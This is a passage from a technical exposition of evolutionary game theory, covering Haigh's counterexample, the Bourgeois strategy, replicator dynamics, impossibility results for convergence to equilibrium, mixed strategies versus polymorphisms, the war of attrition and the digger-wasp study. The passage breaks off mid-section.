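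A steady trickle of defectors would let selection remove unconditional cooperators before they become common, because TIT-FOR-TAT earns 9 against a defector and an unconditional cooperator earns nothing. Other strategies protect Retaliator less reliably against the spread of Mice. Mice do worse than Retaliators against Bullies and Prober-Retaliators, but a Retaliator loses 22.3 on average against a Hawk, whereas a Mouse runs away and earns 19.5. A few Hawks therefore help Mice to spread.

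Rock–Scissors–Paper has no ESS when a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Each pure strategy loses to another, so the only candidate is to play all three with equal probability. A mutant that always plays Rock gets 0 against the mixture and 0 against another Rock. The mixture also gets 0 against Rock, which is no better than the mutant does against itself, so the stability condition fails. If the payoff for a draw is even slightly negative, the mixture becomes an ESS, because a mutant that favours one move draws against its own kind more often than the mixture draws against it. If the payoff is slightly positive, the mutant can invade.

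In an appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, the mathematician John Haigh showed that some games have no ESS even without such ties. Apart from trivial cases, any game with two pure strategies has one. His counterexample has three, here called X, Y and Z:

| | Meets X | Meets Y | Meets Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Y** | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| **Z** | 1 | 4 | 3 |

In one game with three strategies, Y can invade a population of Xs, Z can invade Ys and X can invade Zs. The only equilibrium mixes X, Y and Z in the proportions 11/37, 17/37 and 9/37. A Z mutant earns 106/37 against this mixture, the same as the mixture earns against itself. But against a Z, another Z earns 3 and the mixture earns only 82/37, so Z can invade and the game has no ESS. When a computer simulated a game of this sort, the population cycled without reaching an equilibrium. Maynard Smith was not worried, because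 every game he and his colleagues had thought of as a model of a real biological process had at least one ESS.

Some theorists have dealt with ties by applying the idea of stability to a set of strategies. In another of the Stanford entry's examples, S1 and S2 earn the same against everything, and both always do better than S3 and S4. Neither S1 nor S2 is an ESS, since a population of either can drift into the other. But every mixture of the two drives out S3 and S4, so the set is stable. This approach doesn't make Retaliator stable, because mixtures of Retaliators and Mice resist invasion only while there are few Mice.

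### Owners and intruders

In the games so far, the two contestants are in the same position, but in many real contests they are not, because one arrived first, or one is male and the other female. Suppose that in the Hawk–Dove game each animal knows whether it is the owner of the territory or the intruder, that it is equally often either, and that ownership does not affect its chance of winning a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker's ownership rule, known as Bourgeois, is to play Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. Against a Bourgeois opponent, an owner faces a Dove and earns 2 by playing Hawk or 1 by playing Dove. An intruder faces a Hawk and earns 0 by retreating or −2 by fighting. An animal playing Bourgeois would therefore do worse by changing its action in either role, so Bourgeois is a strict equilibrium and an ESS.

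The old mixture, which plays Hawk with probability 1/3, is no longer an ESS. A Bourgeois mutant earns 2/3 against the mixture, as every strategy does, but it earns 1 against another Bourgeois, while the mixture earns only 1/3 against a Bourgeois. The opposite rule, under which owners retreat and intruders fight, is also an ESS.

Maynard Smith proved in 1974 that a difference such as who arrived first can settle contests that would otherwise go to whichever animal persists longer. As evidence he cited Hans Kummer's experiment on hamadryas baboons. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male did not challenge the first. When Kummer later reversed the males' roles and used a different female, the male who had arrived first again kept her. A difference in strength cannot explain both results.

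Reinhard Selten proved in 1980 that, when the two contestants always have different roles, only strict equilibria can be ESSs, so a strategy that randomises in any role cannot be one. Suppose that everyone plays Hawk with probability 1/3 in both roles, and a mutant always plays Hawk as owner but behaves like the incumbents as intruder. Against incumbents the mutant earns 2/3, the same as they earn against each other. When two mutants meet, only one of them is the owner, and it faces an intruder that behaves exactly as an incumbent would. Mutants and incumbents therefore both earn 0 on average against a mutant, so the stability condition fails. In the game without roles, extra Hawks did worse because they met one another, but here the extra Hawks are all owners, and owners never meet.

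Selten's result means that many ordinary games have no ESS once the players have roles. For example, the coin-matching game between Rowena and Colin has none, because its only equilibrium requires both to randomise.

### What the definition assumes

The derivation assumes a very large population. In a small one, a mutant can do better than the incumbents by harming them, because each incumbent has a real chance of meeting it. Suppose two incumbents earn 3 each when they meet, and when a mutant meets an incumbent, the mutant earns 2 and the incumbent earns 0. The incumbent strategy satisfies the equilibrium condition because 3 is greater than 2. But in a population of two incumbents and one mutant, where everyone meets everyone else equally often, the mutant averages 2 and each incumbent averages 1.5.

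An ESS's resistance to invasion also depends on individuals meeting at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, played once, defection is a strict equilibrium and so an ESS. But if cooperators meet each other with probability r and meet defectors otherwise, a rare cooperator earns 3r and a defector earns about 1, so cooperation can invade when r is above one third. Biologists call this tendency of like to meet like *assortment*.

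The derivation also introduces one kind of mutant at a time, but two kinds can sometimes spread together when neither could alone. Suppose an incumbent earns 1 in every meeting. Two mutants, A and B, also earn 1 against incumbents, but each earns 0 against its own kind and 3 against the other. Alone, either one dies out. If both appear in equal numbers, each averages 1.5 against the mutants it meets, and both spread. The definition excludes this incumbent only if the modeller allows mixed strategies, because a mutant that plays A and B half the time each also earns 1.5 against its own kind.

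The result therefore depends on which strategies the modeller includes, and real animals can behave in ways that none of the five programmed strategies could. Maynard Smith and Price noted that the best reply to a Hawk in their table is to run away, so animals would benefit from recognising a reckless opponent. Animals would then benefit from faking a rage, and after that from challenging the fakers. Maynard Smith and Price suggested that the only lasting advantage might come from a signal that cannot be faked. They gave the bull elephant in musth as a possible example. Musth is a periodic state of aggression in which a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face and other elephants keep away.

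### Sexual inheritance

The assumption geneticists have criticised most is that offspring have the same strategy as their parents. Zeeman acknowledges that assuming individuals breed true "avoids the question of sex". For behaviour found in only one sex, he suggests assuming that this sex breeds true.

In sexual species, inheritance can keep a population from reaching an ESS. Suppose that an animal is a Retaliator only if it inherits both variants of a gene, one from each parent. On average, half the young of two Retaliators inherit two copies of the same variant and are not Retaliators, so Retaliators can never make up the whole population, however well they do. The same problem can arise when the ESS is a mixture. In a Hawk–Dove game with V = 3 and C = 5, the ESS is 60% Hawks. If Hawks are the animals with both variants, they cannot exceed half the population under random mating. At that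 point Hawks earn 1 and Doves earn 0.75, but Hawks cannot become more common.

One reply is that the obstacle lasts only until a suitable mutation appears. In the last example, a third variant that turned any animal carrying it into a Hawk would spread, because Hawks are doing better. Ilan Eshel and Marcus Feldman developed this argument in the 1980s by asking which populations can resist new genetic variants as well as changes in the existing ones. Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that halts at temporary stops until a new passenger, a mutation, sets it moving again. The last stop must be a Nash equilibrium. The argument supports using an ESS to predict where evolution eventually leads if the right mutations occur, but at any particular moment a population may be at a temporary stop.

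Biologists who study behaviour in the field seldom know which genes are involved. They usually assume the simplest inheritance, in which each strategy breeds true, and hope that the real genetics would not change the answer much. Alan Grafen named this practice the "phenotypic gambit" in 1984. A successful prediction is the only evidence that the assumption was safe in a given case.

Schuster and colleagues point out that if both players always receive the same payoff, the equation for the spread of strategies is the same as a standard equation in population genetics. The variants of a gene are the strategies, and the fitness of each pair of variants is the payoff. Sexual inheritance can therefore be treated as a game in which the players are genes, but an outcome that is stable for the genes may not be an ESS for the animals.

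Genetic constraints do not apply when people copy behaviour from one another, but people may copy a strategy incompletely. In a peaceful population, a Retaliator fights only conventionally, just as a Mouse does. Someone who imitates a Retaliator may therefore learn the restraint without the readiness to hit back, so Mice could become more common through faulty copying as well as by chance.

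## Replicator dynamics

The two conditions for an ESS determine whether a few mutants would do worse than everyone else. Predicting a population's course from any other starting point requires a rule for how the strategies' shares change over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978) supplied such a rule, an equation that calculates each strategy's growth from the payoffs. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund later named it the replicator equation, after Dawkins's word for anything that is copied.

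### Growth by breeding

Suppose each carrier of a strategy leaves copies at a background rate that is the same for everyone, plus the payoff that the strategy currently earns. The number of carriers of strategy i then grows at the background rate plus πᵢ, the payoff of i. The population as a whole grows at the background rate plus π̄, the average payoff. The share of i, written xᵢ, is the first number divided by the second, and a fraction grows at the rate of its top minus the rate of its bottom. The background rate cancels, which leaves

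dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

When 10% of a population are Hawks in the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 6, Hawks earn 1.6 and Doves 0.9, so the average payoff is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.97. Hawks earn 0.63 more than the average, so their share grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.063 per unit of time. A tenth of a unit later, their share is about 10.6%, and the growth rate has to be recalculated because the payoffs have changed slightly.

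With only two strategies, the equation reduces to x(1 − x) times the difference between their payoffs. Here that is x(1 − x)(1 − 3x), where x is the share of Hawks. This is positive when x is between 0 and 1/3 and negative when x is between 1/3 and 1, so the population moves towards one third Hawks from either side. Starting from 10%, the share of Hawks reaches 30% after about 3.9 units of time. Close to one third, the remaining gap roughly halves with every unit.

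The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts instead from separate generations, in which a strategy's next share is its present share times its fitness, divided by the average fitness. If every animal has a background fitness of 10, Hawks have 11.6 and the average is 10.97, so the share of Hawks rises from 10% to 10.57%. This change is the replicator equation's 0.063 divided by 10.97. Dividing every strategy's growth by the same number slows the change in shares without altering its direction. The replicator equation is therefore a good approximation when shares change little in one generation, but it can mislead when they change a lot.

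### Growth by imitation

People who copy one another can produce the replicator equation without anyone being born or dying. Suppose that each person occasionally compares payoffs with a randomly chosen member of the population. They switch to the other person's strategy only if that person is doing better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

In the population with 10% Hawks, a Dove looks at a Hawk in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of comparisons. The Hawk's payoff is 0.7 higher, so Doves turn into Hawks at a rate proportional to 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.063. Hawks who look at Doves see a lower payoff, so they don't switch. With more strategies, the net flow from strategy j to strategy i is xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ), and summing over all j gives xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄) again.

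*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) describes other imitation rules that also produce the replicator equation. Under one rule, people are more likely to switch the worse they are doing, and those who switch copy whoever they happen to meet. Other imitation rules produce different equations. If observers always copy anyone who is doing better, however small the difference, a strategy spreads when its payoff is above the median, rather than above the mean as in the replicator equation. A modeller who uses the replicator equation for people is therefore making a claim about how they imitate. Some simple rules for learning from reward also produce the equation, as a later section explains.

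### Rest points, equilibria and stability

A *rest point* is a population state in which no strategy's share changes. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, because the strategies in use all earn the same payoff, and so earn the average, while unused strategies have no carriers to reproduce.

Some rest points are not equilibria, because the equation only changes the shares of strategies already present and cannot introduce a missing one. An all-Dove population is at rest because its share of Hawks is zero, and zero times any growth rate is zero. Every population with a single strategy is at rest, however badly that strategy does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of unconditional cooperators stays unchanged as long as no defector appears.

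Such a state does not survive a small disturbance. If one animal in a thousand is a Hawk, the share of Hawks doubles about every 0.7 units of time until they are common. In any game, if a rest point is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy that nobody uses would earn more than the average there. Small changes in the shares change payoffs only slightly, so that strategy would also beat the average everywhere nearby. However few carriers it starts with, it grows at a steady rate until the population has moved away. A rest point is *stable* if a population that starts close enough to it stays close. Every stable rest point is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The same argument lies behind Weibull's result about populations that start with every strategy present and settle down.

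Hofbauer and Sigmund remove the false rest points by adding a small, steady inflow of carriers of every strategy, so that no strategy can stay absent. The population then has a rest point at which no strategy earns more than a tiny amount above the average. As the inflow shrinks to zero, this rest point approaches a Nash equilibrium. This uses a population instead of players to prove Nash's theorem for symmetric games, in which both players have the same strategies and payoffs.

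An equilibrium can be unstable. In the game from the previous section where two As earn 2 each, two Bs earn 1 each and a mixed pair earns nothing, a population with one third As is an equilibrium. The share of As, x, changes at the rate x(1 − x)(3x − 1), which is the Hawk–Dove expression with its sign reversed. A population with more than one third As therefore moves toward all As, and one with less than a third moves toward all Bs.

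An ESS, by contrast, always attracts nearby states. Taylor and Jonker proved this with an extra condition that excludes certain borderline games, and Josef Hofbauer and colleagues removed the condition in 1979. Their proof uses local superiority, which means that an ESS earns more against any nearby strategy than that strategy earns against itself. They raise each strategy's share to the power of the probability with which the ESS plays that strategy, then multiply the results. For Hawk–Dove this gives x^(1/3) × (1 − x)^(2/3), which is largest when x is 1/3. Under the replicator equation, the product grows at a proportional rate equal to what the ESS would earn in the present population minus the average payoff. Local superiority makes this difference positive at every other state near the ESS, so the product rises toward its maximum and the population approaches the ESS. In Hawk–Dove the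 difference is the 3(x − 1/3)² of the previous section, so x approaches 1/3 from any mixture of Hawks and Doves.

The converse fails, and Taylor and Jonker gave a counterexample. This game shows the same thing:

| | Meets X | Meets Y | Meets Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| **Y** | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| **Z** | −3 | 4 | 0 |

In a population with one third of each, every strategy earns 1/3. A theorem of Zeeman's on games in which three strategies beat one another in a circle implies that any population containing all three spirals in towards this state. But the strategy that plays each with probability 1/3 is not an ESS. A mutant that always plays X earns as much against this mixed strategy as the mixed strategy earns against itself, and against another X the mutant earns 0 while the mixed strategy earns −1/3. X can therefore invade a population in which everyone randomises this way.

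The two results are consistent because the populations carry different strategies. When there are separate carriers of X, Y and Z, an excess of X helps Y, Y then multiplies, and the excess disappears. When every incumbent carries the same randomising strategy, there are no carriers of Y to multiply. Ross Cressman proved that being an ESS is equivalent to a stronger kind of stability, in which the population's average behaviour returns to the ESS if it starts close to it, whatever mixed strategies the individuals carry.

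These theorems give one reason to expect a Nash equilibrium. If a population stays in the same state despite small disturbances, that state must be an equilibrium, because otherwise some rare strategy would spread. In some games the population never settles into such a state, so this reasoning doesn't apply to them.

### Cycles

In Rock–Scissors–Paper, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, Rock's average payoff is the share of the population playing Scissors minus the share playing Paper, and the other two follow the same pattern. Suppose half the population plays Rock, 30% Paper and 20% Scissors. Paper then averages 0.3, Rock −0.1 and Scissors −0.2, so Paper spreads. Once Paper is common, Scissors does well, and once Scissors is common, Rock does well.

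The population does not approach equal shares. The product of the three shares grows at a rate equal to the sum of the three payoffs minus three times the average payoff, and both the sum and the average are always zero. The product therefore stays at 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.03, while at equal shares it would be 1/27, or about 0.037. The population moves around a closed loop, with each share rising to about 52% and falling to about 18%. Over a full loop, however, each strategy's average share is one third, its equilibrium share.

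With a small change to the payoffs, the population no longer follows a closed loop. If both players lose a little in a draw, the product of the shares rises and the population spirals in to equal shares, which are then an ESS. If both gain a little in a draw, the population spirals outwards and passes ever closer to states in which nearly everyone plays the same move. The time averages may not settle down either. Hofbauer and Sigmund also consider people who switch to the best reply to the current population instead of copying others. If players lose more from a defeat than they gain from a win, the population ends up cycling around a fixed triangle.

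Separate generations make cycling more likely. In the ordinary game, each share is multiplied in every generation by one plus its payoff divided by the background fitness. These three multipliers average 1, and three unequal positive numbers that average 1 have a product below 1. The product of the shares therefore falls every generation, and the population spirals outwards, whereas under the continuous equation it goes round a loop. The same overshooting can make an ESS unstable, as Taylor and Jonker pointed out. With a background fitness of 2 and a payoff of −0.1 for each draw, equal shares are an ESS, yet a population near them moves away.

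With four strategies, computer simulations of the replicator equation show chaos, in which two populations that start almost identical eventually follow quite different paths.

Using a separate population for each position in the game also prevents some equilibria from attracting all nearby states. In the Hawk–Dove game, the payoff to a Hawk in one population then depends on the share of Hawks in the other. Suppose Hawks make up 30% of the first population and 40% of the second. Hawks do worse than Doves in the first and better in the second, so the gap widens until the first population is all Doves and the second all Hawks. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that in two-population games generally, apart from changes of speed, the flow through states with every strategy present behaves like an incompressible fluid, which cannot all drain into one point. Only strict equilibria, in which each population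 uses a single strategy, attract all nearby states.

### Whether any process always reaches equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, showed that a very large class of adjustment rules shares these failures with the replicator equation. They call a rule *uncoupled* if each player's adjustment depends on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of the others. The players need not be trying to do better. The replicator equation for separate populations is uncoupled, and so is switching to the best reply.

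In one of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples, three players each have two strategies. The first wants to do the opposite of the second, the second the opposite of the third, and the third the opposite of the first. The only equilibrium has all three mixing half and half. Suppose the first player slips to playing one strategy 51% of the time while the others stay at 50%. Slightly changing only the third player's payoffs gives a game in which this is the equilibrium. A rule that always leads to equilibrium must leave the first player at 51% in that game. The first player's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule leaves that player at 51% in the original as well. The same argument applies to the other two, so no player corrects their own slips. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink therefore add up to zero. The disturbances cannot all shrink, so the equilibrium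 is not stable in the sense Hart and Mas-Colell require.

Players who follow an uncoupled rule know their own payoffs and what the others are doing. As Hart and Mas-Colell note, Aumann and Brandenburger showed that rational players with exactly this information are in equilibrium as long as nobody changes strategy, so reaching an equilibrium is harder than being in one.

The theorem concerns guarantees that cover every game, so uncoupled rules can still reach equilibrium in particular kinds. They can do so in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, since a player's own payoffs then reveal the opponent's. They also work in *potential games*, in which a single quantity rises whenever a player gains by changing strategy alone. *Stable games*, in which a strategy's payoff falls relative to the others as more people adopt it, are also favourable. Hawk–Dove is one. *Heterogeneous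 responsiveness to environmental stimuli* (2025) has another, whose only symmetric equilibrium attracts nearby states under the replicator equation and many other dynamics.

In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell found uncoupled procedures that almost surely reach a pure-strategy equilibrium in every game that has one, if players experiment at random and remember the last two periods of play.

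Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction on what players know. They used this game, with the row player's payoff on the left:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **C** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **B** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are equilibria, and they form a ring: (T, L), (T, R), (C, R), (C, M), (B, M), (B, L) and back to (T, L). At each step one player switches between two strategies that earn the same, and every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a closed loop in the space of all the players' possible mixtures, and that space has no holes.

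Milionis and colleagues required a continuous, deterministic process that leaves every equilibrium fixed, and a quantity that falls steadily along every path outside the equilibria and has the same value all round the loop. Such a process would shrink the solid space smoothly into a thin tube around the loop, which is impossible for the same reason that a rubber disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing. So whatever the process, some starting points do not lead to the equilibria in the required way.

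How much this proves depends on that requirement. Even in this game, a process that moves every other state straight towards one chosen equilibrium reaches an equilibrium from every starting point. It fails the requirement because it leads away from the other equilibria on the loop or, if those are held fixed, away from states right next to them.

The game also has many exact ties, which a tiny change to the payoffs would remove. Such ties are rare in random payoffs, though they can have a systematic cause, as with Retaliator and Mouse. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, extends the result to games without exact ties. With payoffs from 0 to 1, there are games where no process converges even to the approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than about 0.09 by switching. The extension requires the process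 to stand still at every approximate equilibrium, which is a strong assumption because players there could still gain something.

In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) study the games without such ties. Some processes always reach equilibrium in these games, including one that moves straight towards a chosen equilibrium. But to follow it, the players must already have found that equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every process guaranteed to converge has a similar flaw, so that even computing the next step is infeasible in large games. They proved this, under standard assumptions in computer science, for the two families of convergent processes they constructed. They also give reasons why the usual proof methods are unlikely to settle the general case.

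If the conjecture is right, it also limits populations. Copying whoever is doing better takes almost no computation at each step, so no rule that simple could reach equilibrium in every game.

The economist Larry Samuelson answers worries about convergence by arguing that elsewhere economists require no more than "stable implies Nash". They routinely study the price at which supply equals demand without proving that the market will reach it. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that the parallel is close, since no natural rule for adjusting prices is guaranteed to reach equilibrium either. Samuelson's argument is a fair defence of using equilibrium to describe a population that has visibly settled, but it does not help with Rock–Scissors–Paper, where the equation predicts that the population will keep moving.

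In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose treating wherever a process goes in the long run as the outcome of the game. They describe this outcome with the *chain recurrent set*, which contains every state the process can return to with occasional nudges, however small. A process always approaches this set, so the prediction cannot fail in the way that Nash equilibrium does. But it can be too weak to be useful. In ordinary Rock–Scissors–Paper, every state with all three moves present lies on a closed loop, so the set contains every possible population.

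## Mixed strategies as a mixed population or as individual randomising

In the Hawk–Dove game with V = 2 and C = 6, selection brings the frequency of Hawk play to one third, which can occur in two kinds of population. The first is a *polymorphism*, a population in which different individuals carry different strategies. Here, a third of the animals always play Hawk and the rest always play Dove. In the second, every animal carries the same mixed strategy and plays Hawk one time in three. In both populations, an animal that meets opponents at random faces Hawk play in a third of its contests.

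A population can also combine animals that randomise with animals that always play the same strategy. Suppose half the animals play Hawk one time in three, a sixth always play Hawk and a third always play Dove. Hawk is again played one third of the time, and every animal's expected payoff is 2/3. Hofbauer and Sigmund give a form of the replicator equation for populations whose members may carry mixed strategies, in which each type's payoff depends on the population's average strategy. When that average is one third Hawk, all types have the same payoff, so selection does not change their shares. Selection therefore determines the average, but the mix of types that produces it depends on history and chance.

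### Why an indifferent player would randomise

A classical player in a mixed equilibrium has no reason to choose the equilibrium proportions. Interpreting the mixture as a population, as Fisher and Lewontin had already done for whole species, removes this puzzle because selection, not choice, sets the share of Hawks.

Selection also acts on animals that randomise. If they all played Hawk 40% of the time, mutants that played it less often would spread. But selection on any one animal's probability is weak when the population average is near equilibrium. Suppose 1% of the animals play Hawk half the time and the others play it a third of the time. The average payoff to the 1% is only about 0.0008 lower, so individuals could differ considerably in how often they play Hawk, and selection would be slow to remove the differences.

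John Harsanyi published a solution for reasoning players in 1973, the year of Maynard Smith and Price's paper. He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player knows. For example, suppose each player in the Hawk–Dove game gets a private bonus for playing Hawk, equally likely to be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. A player who expects the opponent to play Hawk with probability x should play Hawk when the bonus exceeds 3x − 1. In equilibrium, each player plays Hawk when the bonus exceeds about 0.03, which happens 34.4% of the time. If the bonus ranges only from −0.01 to 0.01, each plays Hawk 33.4% of the time, and this frequency approaches one third as the range shrinks to zero. Harsanyi proved that mixed equilibria in almost every game can arise in this way. Game theorists call this *purification*, because pure strategies replace the mixed one.

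Nobody randomises in Harsanyi's account or in a polymorphism. Opponents seem random only because others don't know their bonus, in Harsanyi's account, or their type, in a polymorphism. Harsanyi's players need correct beliefs about how others' bonuses vary and how others respond to their own bonuses. A polymorphism needs no beliefs, but it does need a population and time for selection to act. Hawks and Doves in a polymorphism earn the same, whereas Harsanyi's players nearly always do strictly better with the action they choose.

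Animals can resemble Harsanyi's players if their behaviour depends on their condition, so that hungry or large ones fight and the others retreat. Field biologists therefore have to consider condition-dependent behaviour as well as fixed types and randomising.

### The war of attrition

In the second half of their 1973 paper, Maynard Smith and Price encountered the two readings while analysing contests in which neither animal can injure the other. The animal that persists longer wins and gains v, and each animal loses one unit for each unit of time the contest lasts. If one is prepared to wait 5 units and the other 8, the contest ends at 5. The first gets −5 and the second gets v − 5. Biologists now call this game the war of attrition.

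No fixed waiting time is stable. If everyone waits for a time m, a mutant that waits slightly longer wins every contest. Longer waits are not stable either, because two animals that both wait for m over a resource worth v earn v/2 − m each on average. Once m exceeds v/2, this payoff is negative, and a mutant that leaves at once does better because it earns zero.

A mixture can be stable only if all waiting times earn the same against it. Suppose an animal has waited for some time and considers staying a moment longer. Staying costs it that moment, and it gains v if the opponent leaves during it. The two balance if an opponent that is still present leaves at a rate of 1/v per unit of time, however long the contest has lasted. This gives the distribution

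p(x) = (1/v)exp(−x/v)

where p(x) is the density of animals prepared to wait for time x. If v is worth ten minutes of waiting, about 10% of animals leave within the first minute, 37% would wait more than ten minutes and 5% more than half an hour.

Maynard Smith proved in 1974 that this mixture resists any mutant with a fixed waiting time m. Every waiting time earns 0 against the mixture, so the mixture resists the mutant if it earns more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. The difference is 2v·exp(−m/v) − 3v/2 + m, which has a minimum of about 0.19v when m is about 0.69v.

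Maynard Smith argued that an average payoff of 0 does not mean the animals use up in fighting everything they win, because v is the difference between winning and losing. If two animals compete for an item of food, the loser can look for another, so v is the effort of finding it, not the energy in the food. The animals would still do better as a group if they settled contests after a very short random time.

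Maynard Smith and Price concluded that a stable population consists either of individuals with different fixed waiting times, distributed in this way, or of individuals whose waiting times vary from contest to contest. The evidence Maynard Smith cited in 1974 fits both kinds of population. In M. J. A. Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end. An observer would have to follow the same fish through many contests to tell which kind of population they belonged to.

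Individual fish might benefit from randomising their waiting times, because an animal with a fixed time reveals it to any neighbour that remembers their last contest. Maynard Smith considered an animal that reveals how long it will wait and cannot then change its mind. If the announced time is below v, the value of the contested resource, an opponent can wait longer and win. Otherwise, the opponent can choose a time at random. Selection therefore works against animals that reveal their intentions.

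A mixed population in the Hawk–Dove game has the same weakness. Suppose a third of the animals are always Hawks, the rest are always Doves, and a mutant can tell them apart. The mutant retreats from Hawks, earning 0, and attacks Doves, earning 2, for an average of 4/3. The other animals average 2/3. If every animal randomised afresh in each contest, recognising individuals would bring no advantage, because every reply would earn 2/3 on average.

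### Where the types hold and the randomisers do not

In a game with only two strategies, the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes, a rest point attracts nearby states exactly when it is an ESS, so a stable polymorphism and a stable randomising strategy always come together. With three strategies they can separate, as the game of X, Y and Z in the previous section showed. Zeeman had published a sharper example in 1980:

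| | Meets type 1 | Meets type 2 | Meets type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **Type 2** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **Type 3** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When each type makes up a third of the population, everyone earns 2/3. If type 1 rises to 40% and the others fall to 30% each, type 1 earns 0.6, type 2 earns 0.3 and type 3 earns 0.5. The average is 0.48, so type 1 keeps growing for a while. But type 1 relies on earning 6 against type 2, which is shrinking. As type 3 grows, type 1 starts to decline. Type 2 then recovers, because it earns 5 against type 3. The population spirals in to equal shares, and a small disturbance shrinks by roughly two thirds every three units of time.

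In a population where every individual plays each strategy a third of the time, a mutant that always plays 1 earns 2/3 against the incumbents, the same as incumbents earn against each other. Against a mutant, another mutant earns 0 and an incumbent earns −4/3. If the mutants' share is m, they earn 4m/3 more than the incumbents. This advantage is tiny at first, but it grows with m and, as in the game of X, Y and Z, there are no separate types that could multiply and reverse it. Starting from 1%, the mutants need about 77 units of time to reach half the population, and they eventually take it over, after which everyone earns 0.

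Type 1 can invade because it is also a strict equilibrium. Against any randomising equilibrium that includes it, a strictly stable strategy of this kind does as well as the incumbents, and it does better than they do against its own kind. A randomising population therefore cannot be stable if one of the strategies it uses is a strict equilibrium. Zeeman proved the related result that an ESS using every strategy attracts every population in which all the strategies are present, so no other state can be stable. In his example, by contrast, some mixed populations go to equal shares and others go to type 1.

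Zeeman also showed that small changes to the payoffs do not affect this pattern. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a family of games with one adjustable payoff, α, in which the equilibrium mixture is an ESS when α is between −16 and 3.5. From 3.5 to 6.5, the polymorphism is still stable but the mixture is no longer an ESS. *Decompositions of two player games* (2011) gives general conditions for games like Zeeman's and an example with four strategies.

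*On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators* (2012) studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players. It uses a three-strategy game from Zeeman in which a population of defectors resists invasion, but for some payoffs the three types can also coexist stably. Defectors would still invade a population of individuals who each randomised among the three strategies in the same proportions as that stable mixture.

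### Relatives, small groups and changing weather

Other conditions favour the randomisers. Alan Grafen analysed the Hawk–Dove game between relatives in 1979. Suppose an animal's opponent has a 1/8 probability of carrying the same strategy because they share an ancestor, and is otherwise a random member of the population. This is a form of assortment. If each animal is always a Hawk or always a Dove, both types earn 0.83 when 19% are Hawks.

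A mutant that plays Hawk half the time earns 0.93 in this population of pure Hawks and Doves. Two related Hawks always fight, whereas two related randomisers often take different roles. Selection therefore favours randomising, and no mutant can do better than individuals who play Hawk with probability 26% once everyone does so. The mixed population and the randomising population have different frequencies of Hawk play, and only the randomising population is stable.

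Population size has a smaller effect. In a group of ten animals that meet one another equally often, a Hawk faces one fewer Hawk than a Dove does, because it cannot meet itself. With four Hawks, Hawks earn 0.67 and Doves 0.56. With five, Hawks earn 0.22 and Doves 0.44. The payoffs would be equal at 4.33 Hawks, or 43% of the group, so a group of fixed types can't settle at equal payoffs. Ten randomisers can settle at a Hawk probability of 5/12, or about 42%, where a single mutant neither gains nor loses. Both the equal-payoff share and this probability approach one third as the population grows.

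In 1998, the biologist Carl Bergstrom and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compared variation within individuals with variation between them, using models that ranged from changing environments to a Hawk–Dove game in a finite population. They found that selection acts differently on the two in ways that the usual ESS analysis does not capture.

In a changing environment, a mixed population and a population of randomising individuals can grow at different rates even when individuals do not affect one another. Suppose a plant of type A leaves 2.4 offspring in a wet year and 0.4 in a dry one, while type B does the reverse. A population that is half A and half B grows by a factor of 1.4 in a wet year, but afterwards six sevenths of it are A. If the next year is dry, it shrinks by a factor of 0.69, and over the two years it has lost 4%. A plant that makes each seed A or B at random leaves 1.4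 offspring every year, so its descendants nearly double in two years. Both populations were half A and half B in the first year, but the randomising plants will replace the others.

### Wasps that dig or enter

Jane Brockmann, Grafen and Richard Dawkins looked for a mixed ESS in the digger wasp *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female usually works alone to dig a nest burrow and stock it with food, but sometimes two females use the same burrow. They fight whenever they meet, and only one lays an egg there. Brockmann had marked individual wasps to follow what each did, including 73 at a site in Michigan over four summers and 33 in New Hampshire over one.

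*Evolutionarily stable nesting strategy in a digger wasp* (1979) tested two models against records from two North American populations. In the first model, some wasps start burrows and others join them. Founders do better when another wasp joins, and founders and joiners are equally successful at equilibrium. The data decisively contradicted this model.

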